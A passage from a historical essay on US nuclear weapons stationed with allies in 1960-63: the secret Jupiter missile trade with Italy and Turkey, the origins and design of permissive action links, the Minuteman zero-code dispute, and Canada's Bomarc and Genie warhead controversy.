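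Some memoirs claim that Kennedy had ordered the Jupiters removed before the crisis and was shocked to find them still in Turkey. Seydi cites the historian Barton Bernstein, who argues instead that Kennedy knew all about the missiles and that his own administration had installed them. The 1961 decision supports Bernstein, but Kennedy may have changed his mind later.

### The promise to Khrushchev

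During the crisis Khrushchev publicly offered to trade his missiles in Cuba for the American ones in Turkey. The Turkish government rejected the offer outright. On 27 October Kennedy told his advisers that the United States could not propose a withdrawal, "but the Turks could offer to do so". The American ambassador in Ankara, Raymond Hare, thought there was a good case for a trade if the right means could be found. But he warned that the United States would lose a great deal if the Turks believed it had traded away their interests to appease an enemy.

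Kennedy did not ask the Turks. That evening his brother Robert, the attorney general, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and promised that the missiles would leave Turkey in "four or five months" if the Soviets removed theirs from Cuba. The promise was verbal, and Moscow had to keep it secret. Burr and Nuti, in *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, count only nine American officials who knew of it, including the president, his brother, Rusk, the defence secretary Robert McNamara and the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, but not Vice-President Johnson.

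The diplomats who would have to persuade the hosts were not on the list either. McNamara assigned his department's general counsel, John McNaughton, to oversee the removal and told him not to ask why, because "I'm not going to tell you."

Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin did not discuss the Italian missiles, but the United States had to remove them too, to make the Turkish withdrawal less conspicuous (National Security Archive, 2023). McNamara had also argued during the crisis that Italy's agreement to the removal of its missiles would put "some additional pressure on Turkey".

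### What Rome and Ankara heard

McNamara raised the withdrawal with the Italian defence minister, Giulio Andreotti, on 13 December 1962 and with his Turkish counterpart, İlhami Sancar, the next day. He told them the Jupiters were obsolete and dangerously exposed, and that Polaris would do the job better. This was true, but not the whole reason. In January, American officials agreed to speak of "replacing" the missiles and to avoid the word "withdrawal". They also agreed not to mention a deadline of 1 April for starting the removal, because a date might suggest a deal or sound like an ultimatum. But McNamara told both ministers by letter that Polaris would be on station on 1 April.

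Kissinger reported from Rome that almost everyone he met suspected an agreement with the Soviets, and that some pointed to the 1 April date as a clue. President Antonio Segni told him that the letter from McNamara, the American defence secretary, had "shocked" him. Segni had risked his political life to support the missiles, and now McNamara was making the same argument about their danger as the Communists. Segni asked why nobody had told Italy earlier if the missiles were so vulnerable.

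Prime Minister Amintore Fanfani visited Washington in mid-January and asked directly whether there had been a trade. Kennedy and McNamara both denied it. Fanfani accepted the withdrawal on condition that the submarines would not be based in Italy and that Italy would take part in a proposed NATO nuclear fleet. By his own account, his cabinet approved the agreement unanimously on 24 January.

Turkey took longer. Its foreign minister, Feridun Erkin, announced in January that the Jupiters would go, but he told Hare that the military had the "final word". Sancar had told McNamara that removing them would leave Turkey in a state of "aloneness". He asked for Turkish personnel on the submarines, and for nuclear weapons for Turkish aircraft before the Jupiters left. Erkin told Hare, who probably did not know the secret either, that Sancar's wish for a physical presence reflected a general unease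 that "things may be happening which affect Turkey" without its government knowing.

The Americans refused to put Turks in the submarine crews but offered other inducements. They promised early delivery of F-104G fighter-bombers if Turkey clearly agreed to dismantle the missiles. They had planned to cut Turkey's military aid to $120 million, which the Turkish military would have seen as a "sudden and catastrophic decline". But when General Robert Wood went to Ankara in March to win over the Turkish chiefs of staff, the State Department let him discuss equipment worth up to $150 million for the following year. He also agreed to a submarine visit to Izmir.

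Italy and the United States exchanged formal notes on 22 March, and Turkey followed in early April. Dismantling began in Italy on 1 April and in Turkey on 15 April, and the last missile in Turkey came down on 24 April. The U.S. Air Force's *A Plan for the Withdrawal and Disposition* (1963) called for returning the warheads and guidance systems to the United States and making the rest "unidentifiable". A former Italian airman recalled his comrades destroying "almost with anger" what they had studied and operated.

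Three Polaris submarines were to replace the Jupiters, and the first arrived at the end of March. They came under NATO's supreme commander, as the Jupiters had, and Italian and Turkish officers at his headquarters would help choose the targets. But the crews were American and the missiles stayed at sea, so the host governments lost the veto they had held over a Jupiter launch. An Italian government paper had proposed keeping the rule that any use needed the consent of both governments, perhaps with mixed American and Italian crews. Andreotti called a two-key arrangement for Polaris the "optimum solution", but recognised that it was impractical in the short term.

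### Were the hosts traded away?

Nash (1997), in *The other missiles of October*, concludes that the United States secretly traded away part of its minor allies' security for its own, even if the weapons were flawed. The timing supports him, since Robert Kennedy had promised the Soviets that the missiles in Turkey would be removed almost seven weeks before McNamara mentioned withdrawal to either the Italian or the Turkish defence minister.

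Some of those ministers were nevertheless glad to see the missiles go, or at least did not mind much. Reinhardt had reported during the crisis that Italian reactions to a withdrawal would probably be manageable, and Italian officials had already shown interest in more modern weapons. Fanfani's coalition relied on the Socialists, who opposed nuclear deployments in Italy, and he accepted Kennedy's argument that the Jupiters were dangerous. Andreotti disliked losing a direct part in nuclear defence, but wanted the matter settled quickly so that it would not become an election issue. The evidence that Turkish ministers felt the same way is weaker. Hare thought the American proposals had impressed Erkin, but Hare was judging his own diplomacy, and the chiefs of staff were "badly shaken up".

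Nash himself lists benefits for the host countries. Both received weapons they might not otherwise have had, and each could reassign more than two thousand skilled technicians. They also got rid of missiles that invited a Soviet first strike, which Polaris was far more likely to survive.

The Italian and Turkish governments both consented to the removal of the missiles, but neither took part in the decision to trade them, and both consented after hearing a misleading explanation. Italy's case is less troubling because its prime minister, Amintore Fanfani, suspected a trade and had his own reasons to accept the withdrawal. Turkey agreed while the United States was making aircraft deliveries conditional on its answer.

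Criss thinks that Kennedy's failure to confide in the Turkish prime minister, İsmet İnönü, did more harm than the trade itself. İnönü had skilfully kept Turkey out of most of the Second World War, and Criss suggests that he might have offered to give up the missiles if Kennedy had approached him in time. This is possible, but Sarper's objections in 1961 and the Turkish government's immediate rejection of Khrushchev's offer make it less likely.

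Neither Italy nor Turkey could have kept a working nuclear missile that the United States had decided to remove, short of seizing the warheads, which the United States held. Senator Richard Russell even suggested secretly taking the warheads back and leaving the missiles in place with dummies. The host would then have kept its crews, launch sites and veto over launches, but would have had no nuclear weapon to launch. Still, in November 1962 William Tyler, the State Department's head of European affairs, warned that removing the missiles without Italian and Turkish consent would expose the United States to a charge of breaking its agreements. The United States also wanted a quiet withdrawal, and a public quarrel would have drawn attention to its missile trade with the Soviet Union. That gave Turkey enough bargaining power to obtain more aid and a submarine visit, but its right to refuse a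 launch did not help it keep the missiles.

The removal caused no serious rift at first, and in Italy it helped the Christian Democrats and Socialists work together. The damage in Turkey came later. In 1964 President Johnson warned İnönü that NATO might not be obliged to defend Turkey if it intervened in Cyprus and provoked a Soviet attack. Rumours of the missile trade spread around the same time, and the Turkish left took both as proof that the United States was an unreliable ally. İnönü told parliament in 1970 that Turkey had learned of an American deal with the Soviet Union, but American officials who knew of the deal did not fully acknowledge it until 1989. American nuclear bombs remained in Turkey after the Jupiters left, and the National Security Archive (2019) gave a figure of 50 for Incirlik air base.

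## Permissive action links, from 1960

In November and December 1960, while the Jupiter sites in Turkey were still only planned, a subcommittee of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured fifteen nuclear installations in eight countries to see how American custody worked in practice. Its members afterward called that custody "fictional". Representative Chet Holifield, who led the tour, later told General Lyman Lemnitzer, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that "for all practical purposes custody had been turned over to friendly nations". The transcript of their conversation (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1962) also covers the remedy that came out of the trip, a coded lock on the weapon itself.

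The committee already distrusted the Pentagon before the tour. James Ramey, a member of its staff, complained in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy* that the Pentagon had not officially told the committee about the two-key system for Thor and Jupiter until the committee asked. Newspapers had printed photographs of the keys while the Pentagon still classified the system as secret. Ramey allowed that there might be good operational reasons for joining American warheads to allied missiles, but objected that the Pentagon had not told Congress when it dropped its assurance to keep them apart.

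### One sentry and an armed aircraft

Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, went on the tour as a consultant and later told a story about it that became famous among nuclear specialists. In the version that Arms Control Wonk's *Greetings from Los Alamos* reproduces, an allied aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons stood on a runway with a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the visitors asked the sentry what he would do if the pilot tried to take off, he said he would shoot the pilot. Agnew told him to shoot the bomb, presumably because a damaged bomb would be unlikely to explode as designed.

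The same account calls the details "hazy" and leaves open whether the aircraft was German or Turkish. Gizmodo, drawing on the National Security Archive, places the conversation at a West German base in 1960, but this version also relies on what Agnew remembered years later.

A document from the time supports the setting, though not the conversation. In April 1962 a State Department observer joined a group from the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission that was inspecting allied bases, and he described the visits in *Operation of NATO Stockpile Program* (1962). At a German air base he found one American custodian with a pistol beside each armed aircraft, and a German guard with a machine pistol almost next to him. The custodian was to fire only to defend his own life or if the Germans asked him to, so he had no orders to shoot the pilot or the bomb.

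German airmen also controlled the gate to the alert area, and the inspectors could enter only because German headquarters had sent permission the day before. A painted circle around each aircraft marked an area that nobody was supposed to enter alone. The rule originally required two Americans to watch each other, but by 1962 the second person was the German guard.

The Jupiter sites were little better. The host's guards decided who came in, and the Americans could not reach a warhead unless the host's crew lowered the missile. The observer called American custody there "essentially symbolic". He noted that the Americans guarded the storage area at the main base much more tightly, although warheads were rarely there and could not be launched from it. Army weapons worried him less, because their warheads stayed in storage under American guards who could use force to protect them.

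In his judgement, allied forces "could easily help themselves" to any warhead already fitted to an aircraft or missile, and the United States had no effective plan to stop them. He reported no case of an ally trying. His companions from the Atomic Energy Commission were more favourable about the staff and the progress since 1960, but his main concern was whether the custodians had the power to stop an ally, however well they did their jobs.

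Holifield feared spies, saboteurs and a "Colonel's Revolt" in a country with an unstable government, whereas the observer thought the main risk was that an allied force would deliberately seize or fire a weapon during an East–West crisis because its government and Washington disagreed about what to do. He thought the Jupiters' targeting gave some protection, because American officers at NATO's headquarters calculated it and the host country's crews probably could not change it, but a pilot could choose a different target.

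### The order of June 1962

Agnew suggested fitting each weapon with an electronic device, with a master control in American hands. A member of the Atomic Energy Commission was on the tour, and the weapons laboratories soon began work. The idea gained support in 1961, during the Berlin crisis, when the Partridge task force reviewed the control of nuclear weapons in Europe. According to OpEdNews, the task force was satisfied with the safeguards on weapons held by American forces, but recommended further steps to prevent anyone from seizing those assigned to allied forces.

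Kennedy then asked Wiesner, his science adviser, how quickly the United States could fit locks to its weapons overseas and at what cost. Wiesner's answer of 29 May 1962 accompanies Kennedy's order in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). He began with what a lock might be for, and listed four aims in order of difficulty:

1. To stop a single deranged person from using a weapon.
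2. To meet the legal and political requirements for American control.
3. To prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces during high tension or combat.
4. To make a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that seized it by force.

Wiesner thought that existing safeguards already met the first aim at least in part, and that fully achieving the fourth would require a weapon that destroyed itself if someone tried to bypass its lock. He expected the locks then available to give "probably decisive" protection against a deranged individual and to "deter" troops from unauthorised use. He did not promise that they would prevent seizure by an ally, which the State Department observer had just identified as the main danger.

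He set out five programmes, each wider than the one before:

| Alternative | Weapons covered | Approximate total cost | Expected completion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | Jupiter warheads in Italy and Turkey, and bombs for allied aircraft on alert | $3 million | June 1963 |
| II | All weapons assigned to allied NATO forces, except those for British forces based in Britain | $8 million | October 1963 |
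| III | All weapons assigned to allied NATO forces | $10 million | December 1963 |
| IV | The same, plus weapons for American forces committed to NATO, except those based in Britain | $15 million | March 1964 |
| V | The same, plus American weapons based in Britain and on aircraft carriers in European waters | $23 million | August 1964 |

On 6 June Kennedy chose the fifth, in National Security Action Memorandum 160. It committed the United States to buying locks for all nuclear weapons "now dispersed and to be dispersed" to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces would fire them. The administration asked Congress for an extra $23.3 million, less than a quarter of what the United States had reportedly invested in a single Jupiter squadron.

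Locking only the allies' weapons would have cost less than half as much. Memorandum 160 does not explain why Kennedy rejected that option. A National Security Archive commentary, reprinted by OpEdNews, suggests that it was "perhaps" thought inequitable. Holifield's complaints to Lemnitzer support this explanation. He said that White House, State Department and Pentagon officials had insisted on treating NATO members uniformly, and that when they decided to keep two-stage weapons, the more powerful thermonuclear type, off allied alert aircraft, they had taken them off American ones too.

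Wiesner's third aim suggests another reason, which is that an American commander might also fire without orders in a crisis, and locks on allied weapons alone would not stop him. Kennedy may have had both reasons.

### Objections from the military and Congress

When Lemnitzer met the Joint Committee in September 1962, Kennedy had already given the order, but both sides still hoped to limit it. Lemnitzer accepted that locks would be useful in some places, but he questioned whether the United States should install them at all on weapons wholly in American hands. He expected communications to be "tenuous" in a nuclear war. If an enemy destroyed the headquarters that held the codes, American troops might be left with weapons they could not use. "We can be disarmed in effect", he said, by a device the government had hurried into service.

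He had reason for concern, because the 1960 tour had found one base relying on commercial and local telephone lines to reach NATO's supreme commander near Paris. Lemnitzer told the committee that better systems would be working by the end of the year.

Holifield's committee had helped start the project but thought Kennedy had gone too far. It saw no point in locking weapons on American ships, which no foreigner could reach, and feared the locks would cause delay. Members had written to Kennedy in May to oppose the principle of uniformity. Holifield argued that NATO had never meant its members to have identical forces, and that the law required Congress to consider each nuclear agreement on its merits. He wanted the United States to use the locks "in a discriminatory way", against sabotage and espionage.

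Wiesner had anticipated the military's worry about communications. The number that opened the lock could be held at any level of command, and in an emergency the president could have it sent to the American custodian stationed with the unit. The weapon would then be as ready as it would have been without a lock. This should have reassured the generals, but it would also have removed the added protection in the kind of crisis Wiesner's third aim was meant to address.

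### How a permissive action link works

A permissive action link, or PAL, is one of the first barriers against unauthorised use of an American weapon. The warhead will not arm until someone enters the correct code, according to War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine. After that, the crew must still carry out the ordinary steps for setting off the weapon. For a bomb in 1962, these included a final arming action by the pilot in flight.

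The first locks came in two forms. Bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that had to receive a preset number before the weapon would work. Engineers proposed a mechanical combination lock over the arming-plug socket for some bombs that could not easily take this device. The arming plugs for these bombs, for short-range missiles such as the Honest John, and for eight-inch artillery shells would be kept in safes that could destroy their contents. The Davy Crockett, a small nuclear weapon for infantry, got no lock because the available ones were too heavy.

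Wiesner regarded all this as a stopgap. He urged the Atomic Energy Commission to develop an electronic lock inside the circuitry of every future weapon, so that a president could always decide later whether to use it. American engineers later produced several generations of PAL, known in published descriptions as categories A, B, C, D and F. Broadly, the early categories used four-digit codes and the later ones used six or twelve digits. Later categories could also accept more than one code, making it easier to release some weapons while keeping the rest locked, and they locked out a user who entered too many wrong codes.

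The limit on attempts matters as much as the length of the code. Suppose headquarters picks an *n*-digit code at random and the lock allows *k* different guesses. There are 10ⁿ possible codes, so someone who does not know the right one succeeds with probability *k*/10ⁿ. With ten guesses, the chance is 1 in 1,000 for a four-digit code and 1 in 100,000 for a six-digit code. Without a limit, someone could eventually try every code, and a longer code would only make the search take more time.

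This calculation assumes that the code is secret. A longer code does not stop someone who already knows it, so the protection also depends on who holds the codes and when they pass them on. Keeping the code at a high headquarters makes it hard for a unit to misuse, but the code may not arrive in time. The custodian could hold it instead, so that it is always available, but then anyone able to coerce him could get it too. Headquarters also had to decide whether to give each weapon its own number. A shared number is simpler to send, but one leak would expose every weapon that uses it. Wiesner mentioned separate numbers as an option and warned that managing the codes could be "very simple or very complex".

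Under the 1962 system, the president would send his authorisation to the American commander in Europe, who would then send his units an order setting "R-hour", the time of weapons release. With a PAL, the custodian would need the number as well as the order. Wiesner thought this would add little difficulty, because any headquarters that could transmit an order to fire could also transmit a number. But the State Department observer had noticed some confusion about the R-hour messages even among the officers who briefed him at the American headquarters in Europe, and he suggested that the military review the procedure at every level.

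### The dispute over eight zeros

The best-known allegation about careless handling of codes concerns Minuteman, an intercontinental missile kept in silos in the United States. No ally helped operate it, and its lock controlled the missile's launch. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, claimed in his column *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004) that Robert McNamara, who had been Kennedy's defence secretary, wrongly believed that such locks had protected the missiles. Blair said that Strategic Air Command feared the locks would delay a launch, so it set the code to eight zeros and left it there until 1977. HuffPost quotes him as saying that everyone knew the combination.

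After press reports revived the story, the House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon whether it was true. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) quotes the Pentagon's reply that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman. The military also said, as relayed by the blog Commonplace Facts (2020), that enabling a missile and launching it are separate processes, and that two launch control centres must command the launch with codes that neither stores. Blair called the response misleading at best.

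In a 2015 reply on Princeton University's website, Blair cited the June 1973 Minuteman technical manual, which stated that the switches for inserting the code would stand at 00000000 "under normal conditions". He added that, under their checklists, crews had to make sure the panel showed zeros before turning the switch that enabled the missiles. Candler Blog's *The Truths Behind 'Dr. Strangelove'* (2014) quotes the journalist Eric Schlosser, who wrote that more than one source had told him about the zeros.

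The manual is Blair's best evidence, but that sentence does not settle the dispute. The switches might have been kept at zero in peacetime, with another code to follow in wartime. Blair says the checklist had crews enable the missiles with the zeros still showing, which would rule that out, but the evidence for this is mainly his word. The Pentagon directly denies his claim, but the two centres and codes stored elsewhere that it describes were procedures in 2014, so they cannot refute a claim about the early 1970s. Blair is probably right about what the crews did.

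Even if his claim is true, knowing the zeros would not have been enough to start a nuclear war. The crews still needed to give valid launch commands, and HuffPost, citing the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force, reports that arming the warhead involved much more than this code. The zeros would have defeated the purpose of one lock, because it worked only if the people it was meant to restrain did not know its code.

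### What the locks changed in Europe

None of the five programmes to carry out Kennedy's order was due to finish before June 1963, and by then the Americans had dismantled the Jupiters, whose possible misuse had helped to start the project. President and the Bomb's *Document Library* lists a March 1963 directive that gave the PAL project the highest national priority and a July 1964 letter about changes to the installation. The locks were public knowledge by November 1965, when a newspaper report, *N.A.T.O. Allies Have Nuclear Warheads*, said they resulted from the 1960 tour. The report also attributed the removal of the Jupiters to the tour, since Kennedy's promise to Khrushchev to remove them was still secret.

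Before the locks, preventing unauthorised use depended on a custodian acting, and he might be outnumbered, asleep or under orders not to shoot. A locked bomb would stay useless until someone entered the code, even if every American at the base had been overpowered. The lock could not prevent a theft, and Wiesner did not expect it to hold indefinitely against a foreign power that had seized the weapon, but it could give the Americans time they badly needed. The observer learned that evacuating one country's Jupiter warheads would take forty-five hours, even with enough cargo aircraft. At the German base, preparing the bombs for evacuation and getting them airborne would take about four hours and require German vehicles, drivers and guards.

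This delay let Washington leave warheads close to the forces that would use them. The alternatives would have weakened the alert force or required many more Americans. Members of the Joint Committee wanted to move weapons back from the front line so that a commander about to be overrun would not fire them on his own initiative. Until the locks arrived, the observer wanted real American guards at the air bases and a device under American control that would stop allied aircraft from taking off. He thought the United States should also put armed aircraft and missiles in areas that only Americans could enter, to comply with the original understanding on custody. A PAL let an allied aircraft stand ready with its bomb attached. The Thors in Britain never received one, so the American veto there still depended on an officer and his key.

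The locks also changed what would happen if communications failed. A unit cut off from headquarters still had a working weapon if only a guard controlled access to it, but a weapon with a PAL would not work without the code, even if the president had already authorised its use. Lemnitzer's objection was therefore sound, and better radios could only reduce the problem. Anyone who locks an AI model to a remote key would have to make the same choice between preventing unauthorised use and keeping the model usable when communications fail.

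### What the host gained and lost

A PAL gave the host no new power. American custodians and commanders held the codes, and Wiesner's programmes did not give allied governments codes of their own that the United States would need. To refuse, the host still had to rely on existing means, such as a written right of consent or its own crews' refusal to fly. The PAL also made it harder for the host to fire without American agreement.

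Custody was so loose that allied forces could probably have taken the weapons, which gave them a kind of unofficial assured access. The State Department observer thought this might be useful diplomatically. He proposed inviting allied foreign and defence ministers to the air bases to see "how little they need be concerned" about whether they could order their units into action. He hoped this might dampen their interest in "even more exotic arrangements". In the same document, he recommended guards and other measures that would have taken this ability away.

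The hosts may have lost little in practice. Like Britain with Thor, they could not plan their defence around defeating an American safeguard, and trying to defeat one would have risked the American protection they depended on. Nothing in the observer's account suggests that any ally had planned to try. But a host that privately took comfort from having the bombs on its own aircraft had less reason for that comfort once it could not arm them.

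Allied governments' reactions to the locks are poorly documented. Wiesner's memorandum, Kennedy's order and the transcript of Lemnitzer's session record no allied opinion of them, but this tells us little because these were secret American papers about an American decision. Kennedy expected political difficulties, since he told McNamara to consult the secretary of state about them when planning the installation. American officers in Europe were also concerned about allied feelings, and warned the April 1962 inspectors not to make allied personnel think they were under investigation.

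The allies' earlier behaviour is also inconclusive. The National Security Archive's *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part I* describes West Germany and Italy as remarkably compliant in the 1950s, when neither objected to American weapons on its soil or even asked how the United States might use them. By 1961, though, Italy was asking for a right of consent. Locking American forces' weapons too probably made the policy easier for allies to accept, because they could not complain that Washington had singled them out. But control was still unequal, because an allied unit without the code had to wait for another country's president rather than its own.

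## Canada's dispute over Bomarc and Genie, 1957–1963

When Kennedy ordered locks for the nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962, Canada had already bought missiles and aircraft that needed American warheads but had still not decided whether to allow the warheads onto its soil. Italy and Turkey had wanted American missiles partly for standing or reassurance, but Canada had less need of either. Soviet bombers would have had to cross Canada to reach most American targets, so the United States had its own reasons to defend Canadian airspace.

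### Weapons for a battle over Canada

The most likely bomber routes ran over Labrador, Quebec and Ontario in the east and British Columbia in the west. Maloney (2014) explains in *The Missing Essential Part* that air defence planners wanted to destroy the bombers as far north as possible, before they reached the cities and the American bomber bases along the border. The battle would therefore have taken place largely over Canada.

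Canada chose two American air-defence weapons. Bomarc was a ground-launched anti-aircraft missile, and Canada planned to base 28 at North Bay, Ontario, and 28 at La Macaza, Quebec. Genie was a rocket that fighters fired at bombers. Canada's American-made Voodoo interceptors could each carry two.

A nuclear explosion can destroy a bomber without a direct hit. The US Air Defense Command's official history *Nuclear Armament* claims that such weapons multiplied the command's ability to stop a bomber attack "by many times". Canadian officers also worried about the bombs on board. Air Commodore E. M. Reyno argued in August 1962 that the only way to destroy a loaded bomber without risking fallout was to "cook" it with a nuclear weapon at high altitude. He was proposing a publicity campaign, so he had reason to make the case sound simple.

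Without nuclear warheads, the Voodoos could still fire conventional missiles, but the Bomarcs that Canada bought had no conventional warhead. In May 1961 the chief of the air staff, Air Marshal Hugh Campbell, told the defence minister that the North Bay squadron would be "useless" without nuclear ones.

### Buying the carriers first

John Diefenbaker, a Progressive Conservative, became prime minister in June 1957. He soon approved NORAD, the joint air defence command with the United States, without discussing it in cabinet, according to the Diefenbaker Canada Centre's *The Nuclear Question in Canada*. His government chose Bomarc in 1958 and in February 1959 cancelled the Arrow, a Canadian interceptor that the air force had hoped to arm with Genies. That month, Diefenbaker told the House of Commons that Bomarc and similar weapons reached their full potential only with nuclear warheads, and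 that he was confident of an agreement with Washington.

Ministers then began to treat buying the carriers and accepting the warheads as separate decisions. In August 1960 the defence minister, George Pearkes, said that Canada was buying the carriers but would decide on warheads later, depending on circumstances. In December the cabinet directed that the forces have the missiles, bases and training they needed to use American warheads "if and when" the government considered them necessary.

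Preparing the bases before signing a nuclear agreement was defensible in principle, because bases take years to build and a government may want to keep its options open. But American law limited what Washington could disclose without an agreement, and the air force needed that information to prepare properly. American contacts gave the air force a sketch of the Bomarc warhead building, labelled "Floor Plan for Canadian Ordnance Facility", because the full plans would have revealed secrets about the warhead. In 1962 the Americans changed their standard storage building for Genies, and Canada could not get the new dimensions. In January 1963 the air force estimated that the Bomarcs would need 19 weeks to become operational after the government signed, and the Voodoos 12 to 18 months.

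The American ambassador, Livingston Merchant, had lost patience long before that. In February 1962 he complained in *Telegram From the Embassy in Canada to the Department of State* that Canada had taken delivery of expensive equipment that was "next to useless without nuclear tips".

### What joint control meant

Diefenbaker's ministers disagreed about whether to accept the warheads. Douglas Harkness, who succeeded Pearkes in October 1960, thought it unreasonable to buy Bomarcs and leave them unarmed. Howard Green, the external affairs minister, was pushing for international disarmament and believed accepting the warheads would contradict his campaign.

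Diefenbaker said he wanted joint control. In July 1960 he told the Commons that American law required the United States to own the weapons and the president to authorise their use, and that Canadian forces would use them only if the Canadian government also decided to. He thought this was compatible with limiting the number of governments that could use nuclear weapons independently.

Pearkes compared the arrangement to a safe-deposit box that needs both the banker's key and the customer's. He said that Britain already had a two-key lock on the store where it kept American weapons, but the keys for the Thor missiles controlled the launch, not the store. Paul Hellyer, a Liberal, instead compared the arrangement to borrowing "uncle's car" after uncle decided it was safe to hand over the key. His comparison was less flattering, but it made clearer that Canada would have no assured access to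 the weapons.

The memoranda enclosed by White (1962), in *Preliminary Negotiations with the Canadian Government on Possible Nuclear Support*, show that the obstacle to an agreement was weapons in Canada itself. Ministers wanted the country to remain "formally non-nuclearized" because this might help it in disarmament talks. Joint control does not seem to have been the obstacle, since Canadian officials told the Americans in November 1962 that ministers had no particular difficulty with a draft covering Canadian forces in Europe, where American custody would also apply.

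Domestic politics also encouraged delay. In a memorandum to Diefenbaker dated January 1961 and signed R.B.B., Robert Bryce, the secretary to the cabinet, assumed that the prime minister had already decided to accept the warheads. Bryce warned that if Diefenbaker waited until after an election, people might say he had risked the country's security for votes, and named Green as the chief difficulty. Kennedy raised the matter in Ottawa that May, and Diefenbaker agreed in August to negotiate, but the talks stalled after the press learned of their correspondence. By February 1962 Merchant thought the government was "virtually paralyzed" and determined to avoid the issue until after the election. He doubted that public opposition was as strong as ministers feared.

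### An alert without warheads

Diefenbaker hoped to avoid the choice by keeping the missiles unarmed in peacetime and arming them if war came. This would leave Canada free to lobby for disarmament, as Time's *Canada Nuclear Impasse* reported, and still give its forces nuclear weapons when they needed them.

Campbell rejected the idea in February 1962. He said the Bomarc sites would need ninety days to prepare and that, in an emergency, the US Air Force would want its transport aircraft and warhead technicians for itself. Air Chief Marshal Frank Miller, chairman of the chiefs of staff, later added that an attack might come with an hour's warning or less. But Maloney found no sign that the Canadian air force had discussed the options with the Americans before rejecting them, and the air force had even miscounted the special American transport squadrons. He thinks Campbell and Miller did not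 want to offer ministers an easy way out. Their first estimates therefore deserve some suspicion.

The Cuban missile crisis made the problem urgent. On 24 October 1962, two days after Kennedy announced that Soviet missiles were in Cuba, NORAD's Canadian deputy commander, Roy Slemon, asked Ottawa to raise Canadian air defences to the higher American alert level, disperse the interceptors, and allow NORAD to bring nuclear weapons into Canada if necessary. Diefenbaker, Green and Harkness "bowed away" from the last request, according to an account of their meeting with Miller. Diefenbaker reluctantly approved the higher alert only after Harkness went back to him. By then, American strategic bombers had moved to an even higher alert.

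Slemon's headquarters estimated that arming half a Bomarc squadron would take six days and arming a full squadron would take nine. The Voodoos could have collected Genies more quickly by flying to American bases, but NORAD disliked this plan because it would take interceptors off alert and crowd them together just when they might need to disperse.

Maloney also reports that American transports flew some Bomarc warheads to North Bay during the crisis and that crews mounted them on the missiles. If so, the warheads entered Canada before the government had signed any agreement to receive them. The account remains uncertain because Maloney relies on what a Canadian general, Chester Hull, told him and cites no document from the time.

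### The missing part

After the crisis the cabinet agreed unanimously to reopen negotiations. For weapons in Canada, it wanted the warheads, or essential parts of them, to stay in the United States until Canada needed them. American and Canadian officials met in Ottawa on 21 and 23 November and again on 4 and 5 December. They considered three arrangements:

- American transport aircraft would stand by permanently at American bases, loaded with warheads for Canada.
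- Voodoos would fly south in an emergency to collect their Genies.
- The warheads would stay in Canada without one essential part, which the Americans would fly in once NORAD reached a specified alert level.

The first option was slow and expensive. Miller and the diplomat Ross Campbell told their ministers that the second would leave the interceptors too far south, create fuel and reloading problems, and do nothing for the Bomarcs. Ministers also worried that the public would notice the flights. They suggested making such trips a regular training exercise so that people would come to see them as routine.

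The remaining option was the "missing part" arrangement. Stevenson's *Nuclear Secrets and Interpretations of the Diefenbaker Government's Demise, 1962-63* uses records that became public only decades later to describe what the negotiators worked out. For Bomarc, the part would be the warhead's arming plug, and crews could have the missiles ready in less than three hours. For Genie, it would be either a power cable or the rack that released the rocket, and arming would take one to four hours.

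Harkness expected two to three hours' warning of a bomber attack. The scheme would work in a surprise attack only if

*decision time + arming time < warning time.*

If a Bomarc took nearly three hours to arm, two governments would have had almost no time to decide, even with the longest warning. If a Genie took one hour to arm, they would have had an hour or two, but if it took four, it would have been ready too late. Bad weather could have delayed the flights further.

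The delay matters less if the parts move before an attack begins, and the proposal allowed for this by tying delivery to an alert level. But someone still had to decide to send for them. After the crisis, an assessment by the Privy Council Office, the department that served the cabinet, concluded that obtaining nuclear weapons in such circumstances would have been very difficult, if not impossible. Asking for warheads would alarm the public and make the government appear to know that war was coming. This objection is persuasive because Diefenbaker hesitated even to raise the alert level. The scheme would have been slow in a surprise attack, and ministers might have put off using it in a crisis that developed gradually.

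NORAD also warned that a rushed delivery would be riskier than keeping the weapons in proper storage. Two American transports carrying nuclear weapons or parts had had accidents in the 1950s.

Canadian negotiators still believed an agreement was possible. Officials in Washington called the scheme "contrived" and later said it would mislead the public about the state of the air defences. Harkness dismissed the scheme, saying its only purpose was to let the government say that no nuclear weapons were on Canadian soil. Even that claim would have been doubtful under the version that left out one part of the warhead, since nearly all of the warhead would have been in Canada.

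### January 1963

At the start of 1963 Norstad, who was retiring from his NATO command, said publicly that Canada was failing to meet its obligations by refusing nuclear warheads for its NATO forces. Lester Pearson, the Liberal leader, had called in August 1960 for Canada to get "out of nuclear armament completely", but he then reversed his position. He said a Liberal government would accept the warheads because Canada had promised to, and would try to change the country's defence role later. Green was puzzled that Pearson had not waited and "let us stew".

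Diefenbaker asked four ministers to agree on a policy and rejected what they produced. On 25 January he disclosed the secret negotiations in a speech to the Commons and suggested that recent Anglo-American talks on nuclear forces had changed Canada's position. Five days later the US State Department summoned Canadian diplomats at 5.45 p.m. and gave them a press release it planned to publish at 6.15. The department said Canada had not yet proposed any arrangement "sufficiently practical" to contribute effectively to North American defence, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *N. American Defence Row*. The release also contradicted Diefenbaker's account of the talks.

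In cabinet on 3 February, Harkness told Prime Minister Diefenbaker that the country, the party, the cabinet and Harkness himself had lost confidence in him. Diefenbaker asked his supporters to stand. When several ministers stayed seated, he left, intending to resign, but colleagues persuaded him to return. Harkness resigned instead, and on 5 February the government lost a confidence vote in the Commons. The Liberals won the election of 8 April without a majority of seats.

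### How far the warheads brought the government down

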